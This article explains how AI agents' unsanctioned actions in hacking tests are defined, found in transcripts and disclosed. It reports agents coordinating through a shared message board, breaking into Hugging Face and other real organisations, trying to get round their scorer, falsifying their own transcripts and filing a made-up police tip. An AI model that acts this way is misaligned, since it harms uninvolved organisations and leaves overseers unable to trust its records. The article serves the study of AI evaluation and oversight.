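# Reporting and comparing exploitative behaviour of AI models in security testing

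## What counts as exploitative behaviour in a security test?

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for hacking skill, chiefly to find out how much a model could help an attacker. They test agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a command line that work through many steps without a person directing each one. In some tests, agents have attacked the program that marks their work, the computers on which the test runs, or real companies and people, although nobody asked them to. Developers and outside evaluators now publish accounts of this behaviour, but any comparison of whose models behave worst depends heavily on what each organisation chose to count.

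### How a security test works

Many security tests are capture-the-flag exercises, a format that comes from human hacking competitions. The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with weaknesses, and the agent has to break in and retrieve the text. A cyber range is a larger version in which the agent must work its way through a simulated network of several machines. The agent operates from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. Some sandboxes have no internet connection, while others have one on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave agents open internet access so that they could work as a capable human attacker would, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

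A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A scorer, which may be a program or another AI model, determines whether the agent solved the task, often just by checking the submitted text against the flag. The run's transcript records the agent's actions, the output of its tools and, where available, the agent's written reasoning.

Released models usually come with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Evaluators with privileged access often have these filters switched off, because a blocked request shows how good the filter is but little about what the model could do without it. The agent in a security test therefore tends to have fewer restraints than the public version.

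### Permission as the dividing line

Whether an AI agent did something wrong in a security test depends on whether it had permission to attack that target and to use that method. A break-in would be a warning sign in most settings, but in a security test it is the assigned task. An agent that scans a network, steals a password and runs hostile code may have done exactly what the testers wanted, so its behaviour cannot be judged by the type of act alone.

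In an invented example, a tester builds a range that imitates a small insurance company with three machines: a website, a staff file server and a database that holds the flag. The instructions allow the agent to attack those three machines and to download tools from the internet. The tester expects the agent to break into the website, find a staff password on the file server and use it to open the database.

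An agent that takes this route has solved the task as intended. If the tester forgot to change the database's factory password, however, the agent might guess it within a minute. It would skip most of the exercise, but it would still be attacking a permitted machine by a permitted means, and the fault would lie with the test. Such a run is a poor measure of skill, and some test designers refuse to credit it. ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether agents can turn software weaknesses into working attacks, counts a captured flag only if a judging agent also finds that the run used the intended weakness. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) quotes this rule. An agent can fail that check without any misconduct.

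Now suppose that the agent never opens the database. Instead, it finds that it can reach the scorer and alters the program so that any answer passes. Nobody outside the test is harmed, but the scorer was not among the three machines, and the score is now worthless. Or suppose that the agent looks up the real firm that makes the database software and breaks into that firm's systems to look for a way in. The flag it brings back may be genuine, but the break-in harms people who never agreed to take part in a test.

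A scorer that only compares text would give all of these runs full marks, but someone reading the transcripts could tell them apart. Exploitative behaviour means knowingly using a weakness in software, in a scorer or in people's trust in a way the task did not permit. Tampering with the scorer and attacking the software firm both qualify, but guessing the factory password does not. An unsanctioned action is any single act outside the scope the testers had set, whether or not the agent knew that.

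Many acts in real transcripts are harder to classify, and researchers who count them have had to write rules. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, does not count reading the scorer's code without changing it as a breach, because the policy given to the agents did not forbid looking. It does count altering a test, even if the agent's final solution is correct, because it counts by act rather than by outcome. Counting by outcome would record only the runs in which the submitted work was itself a cheat, and would give a lower number from the same transcripts.

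The rule in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, is stricter about evidence. Its reviewers count an exploit attempt only when the agent carries out the action and the purpose is clear from the commands themselves. Written reasoning can support a finding, but the reviewers never require it, since models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning is visible. Attempts that the agent later reversed, or that a safeguard blocked, still count. The reviewers left eleven borderline cases, such as a brief edit to a local build script, out of the total but list them with the published data, so anyone using a slightly different rule can include them.

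### An early case, and what changed

Such cases predate the current generation of models. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* describes one from the o1 system card, the document on the models' tests and risks that OpenAI published in September 2024. The model o1-preview was attempting a capture-the-flag task whose intended route proved impossible. It found a misconfiguration in the computer hosting the test, gained access that the testers had not meant to give, and used that access to obtain the flag instead of breaking into the target.

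OpenAI described the behaviour as harmless and as the sort of system management and troubleshooting expected from such a model. It also said the episode showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning the tendency to gather access and resources because they help with almost any goal. Both descriptions are defensible, because the testers had left the access unsecured, as with the factory password, but it led to their own host computer, which they had not asked the model to attack.

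In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them cheat on the test, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That summer, agents in tests run by outside evaluators also broke into a real website and tried to deceive people who maintain real software.

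### Three working definitions

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* of cases in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". It held 44 cases in June 2026. METR grades each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. The examples of overreach in METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* include breaking out of sandboxes, getting round safeguards and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have. The grades are higher when people would have needed more oversight to catch or stop the agent. METR leaves out tests designed to draw out misbehaviour. Its definition depends on the agent's state of mind, or at least on what a transcript reveals of it, so honest mistakes do not count.

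AISI defines unsanctioned actions by a boundary. Its investigators counted distinct actions "beyond the scope of the testing parameters", though they said they could not be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how AISI applied this definition to two actions by the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Both counted because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated range, which was the authorised area, and neither was necessary for the task. One counted even though it did not work. However, the agents had permission to use the internet, and nobody had told them explicitly what they could and could not do there. Under a boundary definition, an agent can therefore take an unsanctioned action without disobeying any instruction.

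The newest definition comes from voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of agents. Three US agencies issued it in October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance uses the term "SI" (super intelligence) because a recent executive order directs agencies to use it in place of artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the task's scope or maintaining human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk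 of one.

Much depends on the word "uninstructed". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The lawyer Frances Green writes in the National Law Review that the agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if the agent took it because of a prompt injection (a command that someone has hidden in material the agent reads) or a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in the model. The term covers only the agent's own departures from its mandate.

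The three definitions give different results for an incident that OpenAI disclosed in the same post as the AISI findings. Irregular, a security-testing company, had set OpenAI models a capture-the-flag task and told them they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access anyway, and the name of the fictional target happened to match a real web address. One model mistook the real website for part of the exercise, broke into it, and then found and used credentials for operating it.

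This is an unsanctioned action under AISI's definition, since the site was outside the simulated environment. It probably isn't one under METR's, because the model was attacking what it took to be its assigned target, so it did not knowingly overreach. The US definition can be read either way. The operator had told the model to attack a target of that name, so the act looks instructed. But Green's list of the agencies' own examples of control incidents includes exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, and the testers' implicit policy was surely that no real site should be harmed.

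The definitions split differently if, in the insurance example, the agent reads a web page on which a stranger has hidden a command to attack the software firm, and obeys it. AISI's definition still covers the attack, the US definition does not, and METR's would depend on whether the agent recognised that the command had not come from its user. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company criticises the US definition's exclusion for leaving a blind spot for the organisations that agents attack. The objection is fair if the purpose is to count harm, because the firm suffers the same intrusion whoever prompted it. The exclusion makes sense for judging what a model does unprompted, although a buyer would also want to know how readily a model obeys a stranger's hidden command.

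The exclusion also leaves unclear whether another agent in the same test is an "adversarial source". AISI found that one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them. Two careful investigators could easily disagree about whether the first agent was such a source.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when testers push it, while propensity is how often it does something unasked under stated conditions. *PropensityBench* (2025) distinguishes what models "can" do from what they "would" do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that capability tests establish which harms are possible, and propensity tests give evidence about how likely those harms are.

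Capability and propensity also require different evidence. One successful break-in proves that a model is capable of it. Estimating how often the model would try takes many runs, and the estimate holds only for the conditions tested. Limited capability can also hide propensity, because an agent too weak to escape a sandbox will never be seen escaping one, even if it would do so when able.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan, an AI security company, gave the model Beam capture-the-flag exercises with a declared scope. Beam stayed within scope in all five runs where it could solve the exercise that way, but left scope in four of five runs where leaving was the only way to finish. Neither figure measures how often Beam leaves scope in general, and five runs is very few. A model that left scope 45 per cent of the time would still stay within it for five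 runs in a row about one time in twenty.

*PropensityBench* reports similar results on a larger scale. Models that rarely chose a dangerous tool in standard tests, such as OpenAI's o3 at 2.2 per cent, chose one much more often under pressure, at rates of up to 59.3 per cent. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a lack of theory. In ability testing, item response theory estimates a test-taker's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions, so an examiner can predict results on new questions. Most propensity figures, by contrast, are plain averages over the situations the testers happened to choose. The paper proposes extending the same mathematics to propensities.

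### Actions, runs, incidents and rates

AISI's test in July 2026 found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI reported them as one incident. All three counts are correct, and a headline could use any of them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are far from independent observations. Only the share of runs affected, about 8 per cent, is a rate.

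Calculating a rate requires the number of runs in which the behaviour could have occurred, which METR's catalogue doesn't include. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and entered only 18 incidents from them, choosing those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. That is a sensible way to collect instructive cases, but the 18 incidents can't be used to calculate a rate.

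Even a proper rate describes only the tasks it was measured on, and it can differ greatly on others. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites METR's findings that frontier models gamed the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs on its general task collection and in over 30 per cent of runs on a collection of research engineering tasks.

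## How is such behaviour found in the records of a test?

A large security test produces more text than anyone can read, so investigators narrow it down in steps. A network alarm or a complaint from a victim shows that something has happened, and keyword searches find transcripts that may be connected with it. A language model, called a model judge, then checks those transcripts for a certain behaviour, and people read the passages it marks. Investigators then try to trace each claim back to a specific action in a specific run. Real cases can be missed at every step, and the judge can add false ones.

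The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved all of these steps. OpenAI described it in a technical report. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

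### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. From 7 July it launched at least tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, and to capture a flag using one specified weakness. In some tasks, that weakness could not lead to the flag.

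On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks left a request for help in a software store that the sandboxes shared. Other agents came across it and replied, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the store to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents needed only a few hours to work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the flag. Much of the agents' activity over the next few days was aimed at getting past the check they expected. They tried to replace their targets with easier ones, to find out how the scorer worked, and to make their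 transcripts show a legitimate solution. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others, with little of their budget left, agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help the other agents.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face left exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and about 700 took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

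The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them knew they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. In one exception, an agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. In another, the agent that had found the credentials vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, which it considered social engineering.

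### What the alarms caught

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents in training runs were already leaving each other notes in the software store in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

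Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and the resulting alarm led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the weakness and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says this was because the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know about the board or understand what communication between agents meant.

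OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI got in touch the next day only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered the attack after an alarm on 19 July about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating that alarm, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that OpenAI's systems appeared in its records.

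The alarms reported real events, but these were traffic and changes to access rights, and staff had to decide whether they were seeing a technical fault, a security problem or a model pursuing something nobody had asked for. They twice treated what they saw mainly as a problem with the store. Linking the agents to Hugging Face then required records from both companies. A developer with fewer alarms, or whose agents attacked a less observant victim, might have had no incident to report.

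### Choosing which transcripts to read

OpenAI picked the first transcripts for the outside investigators by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. They could use these to reconstruct the attack, but not to estimate what share of agents had joined it. An agent that stayed out left few of the signs OpenAI had searched for, so it was unlikely to be in the set.

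The first set was also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could find the writers of only three of these among the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later found the writers of six of the 15. It then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

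After the investigators had reported this limitation, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected differently. The new search returned ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. Of these, 1,074 came from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent entered this set by making contact with the board, whether or not it went on to attack anyone. The set can therefore support a share: about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents, or 58 per cent, joined the attack. (For most of their final analysis the investigators pooled both sets, which gave about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 100 that only the first search had found are in there too.)

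The 58 per cent covers only agents that found the board, so it describes what agents do once they are in touch with others that are planning something. OpenAI withheld the exact number of runs it launched, but if it launched 20,000, then 3.5 per cent of all runs joined the attack. Neither figure is the rate of exploitative behaviour in the test, since an agent could have cheated without ever using the board. Most of the 700 agents joined within hours of a single discovery on 11 July, so a repeat of the test might produce no attack or a larger one.

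To check the second set, the investigators drew another 100 messages from the period. This time a judge traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote each one. For six more it found the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended early or was missing a stretch of activity, and one message remained untraced. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 per cent of it.

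A sample of 100 is slightly too small for the first claim. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 99 successes in 100 are compatible with a true figure as low as 94.6 per cent. The method also gives more weight to agents that wrote more. An agent that posted once among some 63,000 messages would almost never appear in a sample of 100, so the test measures coverage of messages better than coverage of agents. It also cannot detect messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. The investigators found some of those in other parts of the store and on outside services, but judged them to be a small minority.

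Tracing also helped the investigators work out which agent had persuaded which in individual incidents, because they could usually link a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. Where the link is weak, they mostly say so. In one case an agent agreed, under pressure from others, to sacrifice its own run, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

### What the model judges read

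The main figures for the incident come from different methods, and some are more reliable than others. The 70,000 messages and files were counted by matching fixed text patterns. The copy of the board contained about 1.2 million entries in the agents' format, but most were fragments of files, so counting every entry would have given a total many times too high. The figure of 1,200 agents comes from a keyword search. The figure of 700 attackers comes from a model judge and includes agents that only supported the attack, for example by searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim, recovered about 17,600 agent actions, a figure that counts actions rather than agents.

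The investigators needed model judges because a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, evading security checks or trying to alert a human. The judge explained each passage it marked and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection, and wrote well over a thousand pages of results. The three investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, but only parts of the transcripts, mostly those an agent had picked out. They didn't have time to absorb much of the analysis from some of the searches.

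The investigators found many mistakes. One agent preparing a chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The judge also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled the change as something harmless. The judge's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second judge to review the case, it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, since other agents had approved the plan.

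GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, as about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. A judge from another developer would have eased this worry, though it could well have made the same ordinary errors.

The finding about motive depends on this kind of reading. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them searching for material and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had a judge classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to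 choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent.

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The judge assigned one motive to 97 of the 100 agents and the other to 89, so most were given both. The better argument for the investigators' reading, which doesn't depend on the judge, is that the agents could already produce the flags and many were convinced that their task had no proper solution to steal. They thought they lacked a way past the scorer. This reading is plausible for the group, but it is a weak basis for saying what any one agent wanted.

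The investigators checked their time estimates much more thoroughly than the judge's sweeps, for which they report spot checks but no error rates. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test this method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours out.

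### When the transcript itself is false

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent had tampered with the record so that it showed something other than what happened. The agents' written reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer rather than people, but human investigators read the same record.

The reviewing rule in *OWE-Bench*, that the commands themselves must make the purpose clear, works only if the transcript shows the commands that the agent actually ran. Once agents can falsify entries, an entry no longer proves that a command ran or that its output was real. All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. They argue that if any agent had gone on to conceal its actions completely, they would expect to have seen some intermediate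 cases. This is reasonable, but it relies on their not having found such cases, and they would not have found any concealment that succeeded.

Falsification therefore hardly weakens the positive findings, since hundreds of transcripts, the messages on the board and Hugging Face's own records are all evidence that the attack took place. It weakens negative findings more, such as the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people or never managed to edit earlier parts of their transcripts. Most transcripts had also lost a little activity to technical restarts, which makes the negative findings less certain still. The board may also be less reliable, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator rights that might have let them change it. The investigators think that material changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

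### Correcting for a judge's errors

When a judge's error rates are known, some of the damage can be repaired with arithmetic. Let p be the true share of runs that contain the behaviour. Sensitivity is the share of those runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it correctly leaves alone. Then:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose a test has 10,000 runs, 1 per cent of which contain the behaviour, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. The judge flags 90 of the 100 runs that contain the behaviour and 198 of the 9,900 that do not. That makes 288 flags, or 2.9 per cent of all runs, and about two thirds of the flags are false. A developer that published the raw figure would overstate how common the behaviour is nearly threefold, even though the judge classifies about 98 per cent of runs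 correctly.

The same judge does much better when the behaviour is common:

| True share of runs | Share flagged | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 52% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 17% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 2% |

Solving the equation for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

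In the example this is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, which is 0.01, the true 1 per cent.

The specificity is hard to measure precisely enough. If it were 99 per cent, the same 288 flags would mean a true share of 2.1 per cent. If it were 97 per cent, a judge would produce slightly more than 288 flags even with no real cases. To estimate the specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to check the judge on about 3,000 clean transcripts. That is feasible for short tasks, but not for transcripts of several million tokens.

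Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. If one model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs and another in 2 per cent, this judge flags 2.9 and 3.8 per cent, so the second model appears to misbehave only about 30 per cent more often when it does so twice as often. Using different judges can also create a gap where none exists. If two developers' models both misbehave in 1 per cent of runs, but one developer's judge has a specificity of 98 per cent and the other's 99 per cent, the developers would report 2.9 and 1.9 per cent, and readers would attribute the difference to the models.

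The Hugging Face investigation contains a real example of the problem with rare behaviour. The sweep for agents that considered or tried alerting a human produced ten flags, of which only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents went beyond considering it. If each flag came from a different transcript, the judge wrongly flagged four to seven of about 1,300, a specificity of about 99.5 per cent. That is far better than in the invented example, but about half of the flags were still false because the behaviour was so rare. With so few flags, people could read them all, which for rare behaviour is safer than relying on a formula.

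To estimate how many cases a judge misses, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts as well as the flagged ones, or plant known cases and check how many the judge flags. Wijk and colleagues know that their sweep for transcript tampering missed several instances, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, and they expect the true share to be somewhat above 7 per cent. If the judge had caught 80 per cent of the cases and raised no false flags, the 96 flagged transcripts would imply 120 cases in total, or about 9 per cent.

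No formula can correct for a change of definition. The investigators report that at least 20 per cent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that also included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI's report runs to 37 pages and the outside one to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports agree on most points, but they are not independent confirmations, because OpenAI supplied the outsiders with the transcripts, the copy of the board and most of the explanations of how the systems worked, and used their findings in its own report. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

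The reports differ in places. OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Both may be right if only two of the 14 worked. The reports differ more in the period they cover. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The events in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July therefore appear in detail only in the company's account. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue what their developer intended) as of security.

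OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on seven questions. One, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run experiments on the internal research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The report says at the start that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

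Critics say the investigation was not independent. OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine and publish, and it can refuse to let them in next time if it dislikes the result. Some of these critics want the law to require developers to admit outside investigators after serious incidents. Others object that three people and six days were far too few, and that the investigators had to rely on a judge model that had taken part in the attack. However, OpenAI let them return twice when the first data proved inadequate, and those visits greatly changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying transcripts.

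METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims.

The footnote is a partial concession to the critics. Readers cannot tell which passages would have been sharper without that concern. But the criticism applies more to the choice of questions than to the answers. The investigators checked the transcripts against the messages, so OpenAI could have hidden an agent's part in the attack only by removing both its transcript and its messages from the board. They could not do this for events outside the agreed dates, for which the public has only OpenAI's word.

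## What do developers disclose, and what do they leave out?

Few incidents get an outside investigation like the one at OpenAI. For the rest, the public depends on what the developer chooses to publish, unless someone else finds out first.

A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model. Anthropic used the card for Claude Mythos Preview to describe a test in which it told the model to try to escape from a sandbox. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, the model got out and then went beyond its instructions by posting details of the escape on several obscure public websites. Only the posting was clearly unsanctioned, because Anthropic had told the model to try to escape. A system card can report findings like this one, which the company has before release, but it doesn't cover incidents that surface months later or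 internal models that the company never releases.

Developers also publish incident posts, which are short accounts of a single event, and technical reports with fuller timelines and evidence, such as OpenAI's on the Hugging Face attack. They send private notices to those affected, which become public only if the sender or a recipient discloses them. AISI sent such a notice before it published anything about its July test. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that the institute warned the code-sharing platform GitHub, which then suspended the agent's account and helped notify affected users. Some incidents become public because a journalist or researcher discovers them and the developer confirms the story.

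### Anthropic's three accounts

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It sent out notices on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

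The search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, the company whose set-up had also let an OpenAI model attack a real website. Anthropic stated in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it, and the model then entered a security company's systems. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached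 two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but it did not say in how many the connection was actually open. Without that number, we can't calculate how often Claude does this when it has a real opportunity. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but if the connection was open in only 1,000 runs, the rate among those would be 0.6 per cent, more than a hundred times higher.

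In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which corrected the July post in several ways. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

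The company also withdrew part of its explanation. It had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mistook the real systems for a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The July post alone gives a milder view of both the harm and its cause.

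Anthropic's next report, on 9 October, covered less serious cases, which the company called "unintended" model actions. A summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), lists several. When a university's scientific computing service kept returning errors, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a weakness in the service to run its calculation. Another model obtained data that a government agency offers only for a fee. Some models bypassed limits built into their own web tools.

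In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model made up a sighting and submitted it. The police say the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A reader who hadn't seen this wording would probably assume that the model had broken a rule. The wording makes the case look more like a gap in the rules, though one could argue that a false murder tip is destructive.

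The October report also describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not load, so the model found and submitted the real form. Separately, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. All were incomplete, so the department did not process them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, treats the two accounts as one episode.

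He may well be right, but Anthropic's report named no agency. It also describes another test, in which Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times when it should have stopped before the final step. Readers cannot tell which of the two tests produced most of the 20 applications.

Their dates are uncertain too. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), published by the partisan outlet PJ Media, cites a State Department official as saying that 19 applications were filed in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Hoefer gives only the months, May and August. The White House says Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026. Most of the applications therefore went unnoticed for more than a year if PJ Media has the year right, but for less than two months if they were filed in August 2026.

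### OpenAI, Google and Meta

One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told the government 84 days after the breach, so the company must have taken about eight weeks to discover it. OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

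Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. TechRadar puts the delay at roughly four months. Both figures can be right if Fischer and Presta count from when Google learned of the break-ins, in about July, and TechRadar counts from when they happened.

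TechRadar lists Meta as the fourth developer to disclose unauthorised actions by its agents in training or testing. It counts roughly 30 published accounts from the four companies between July and October, and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

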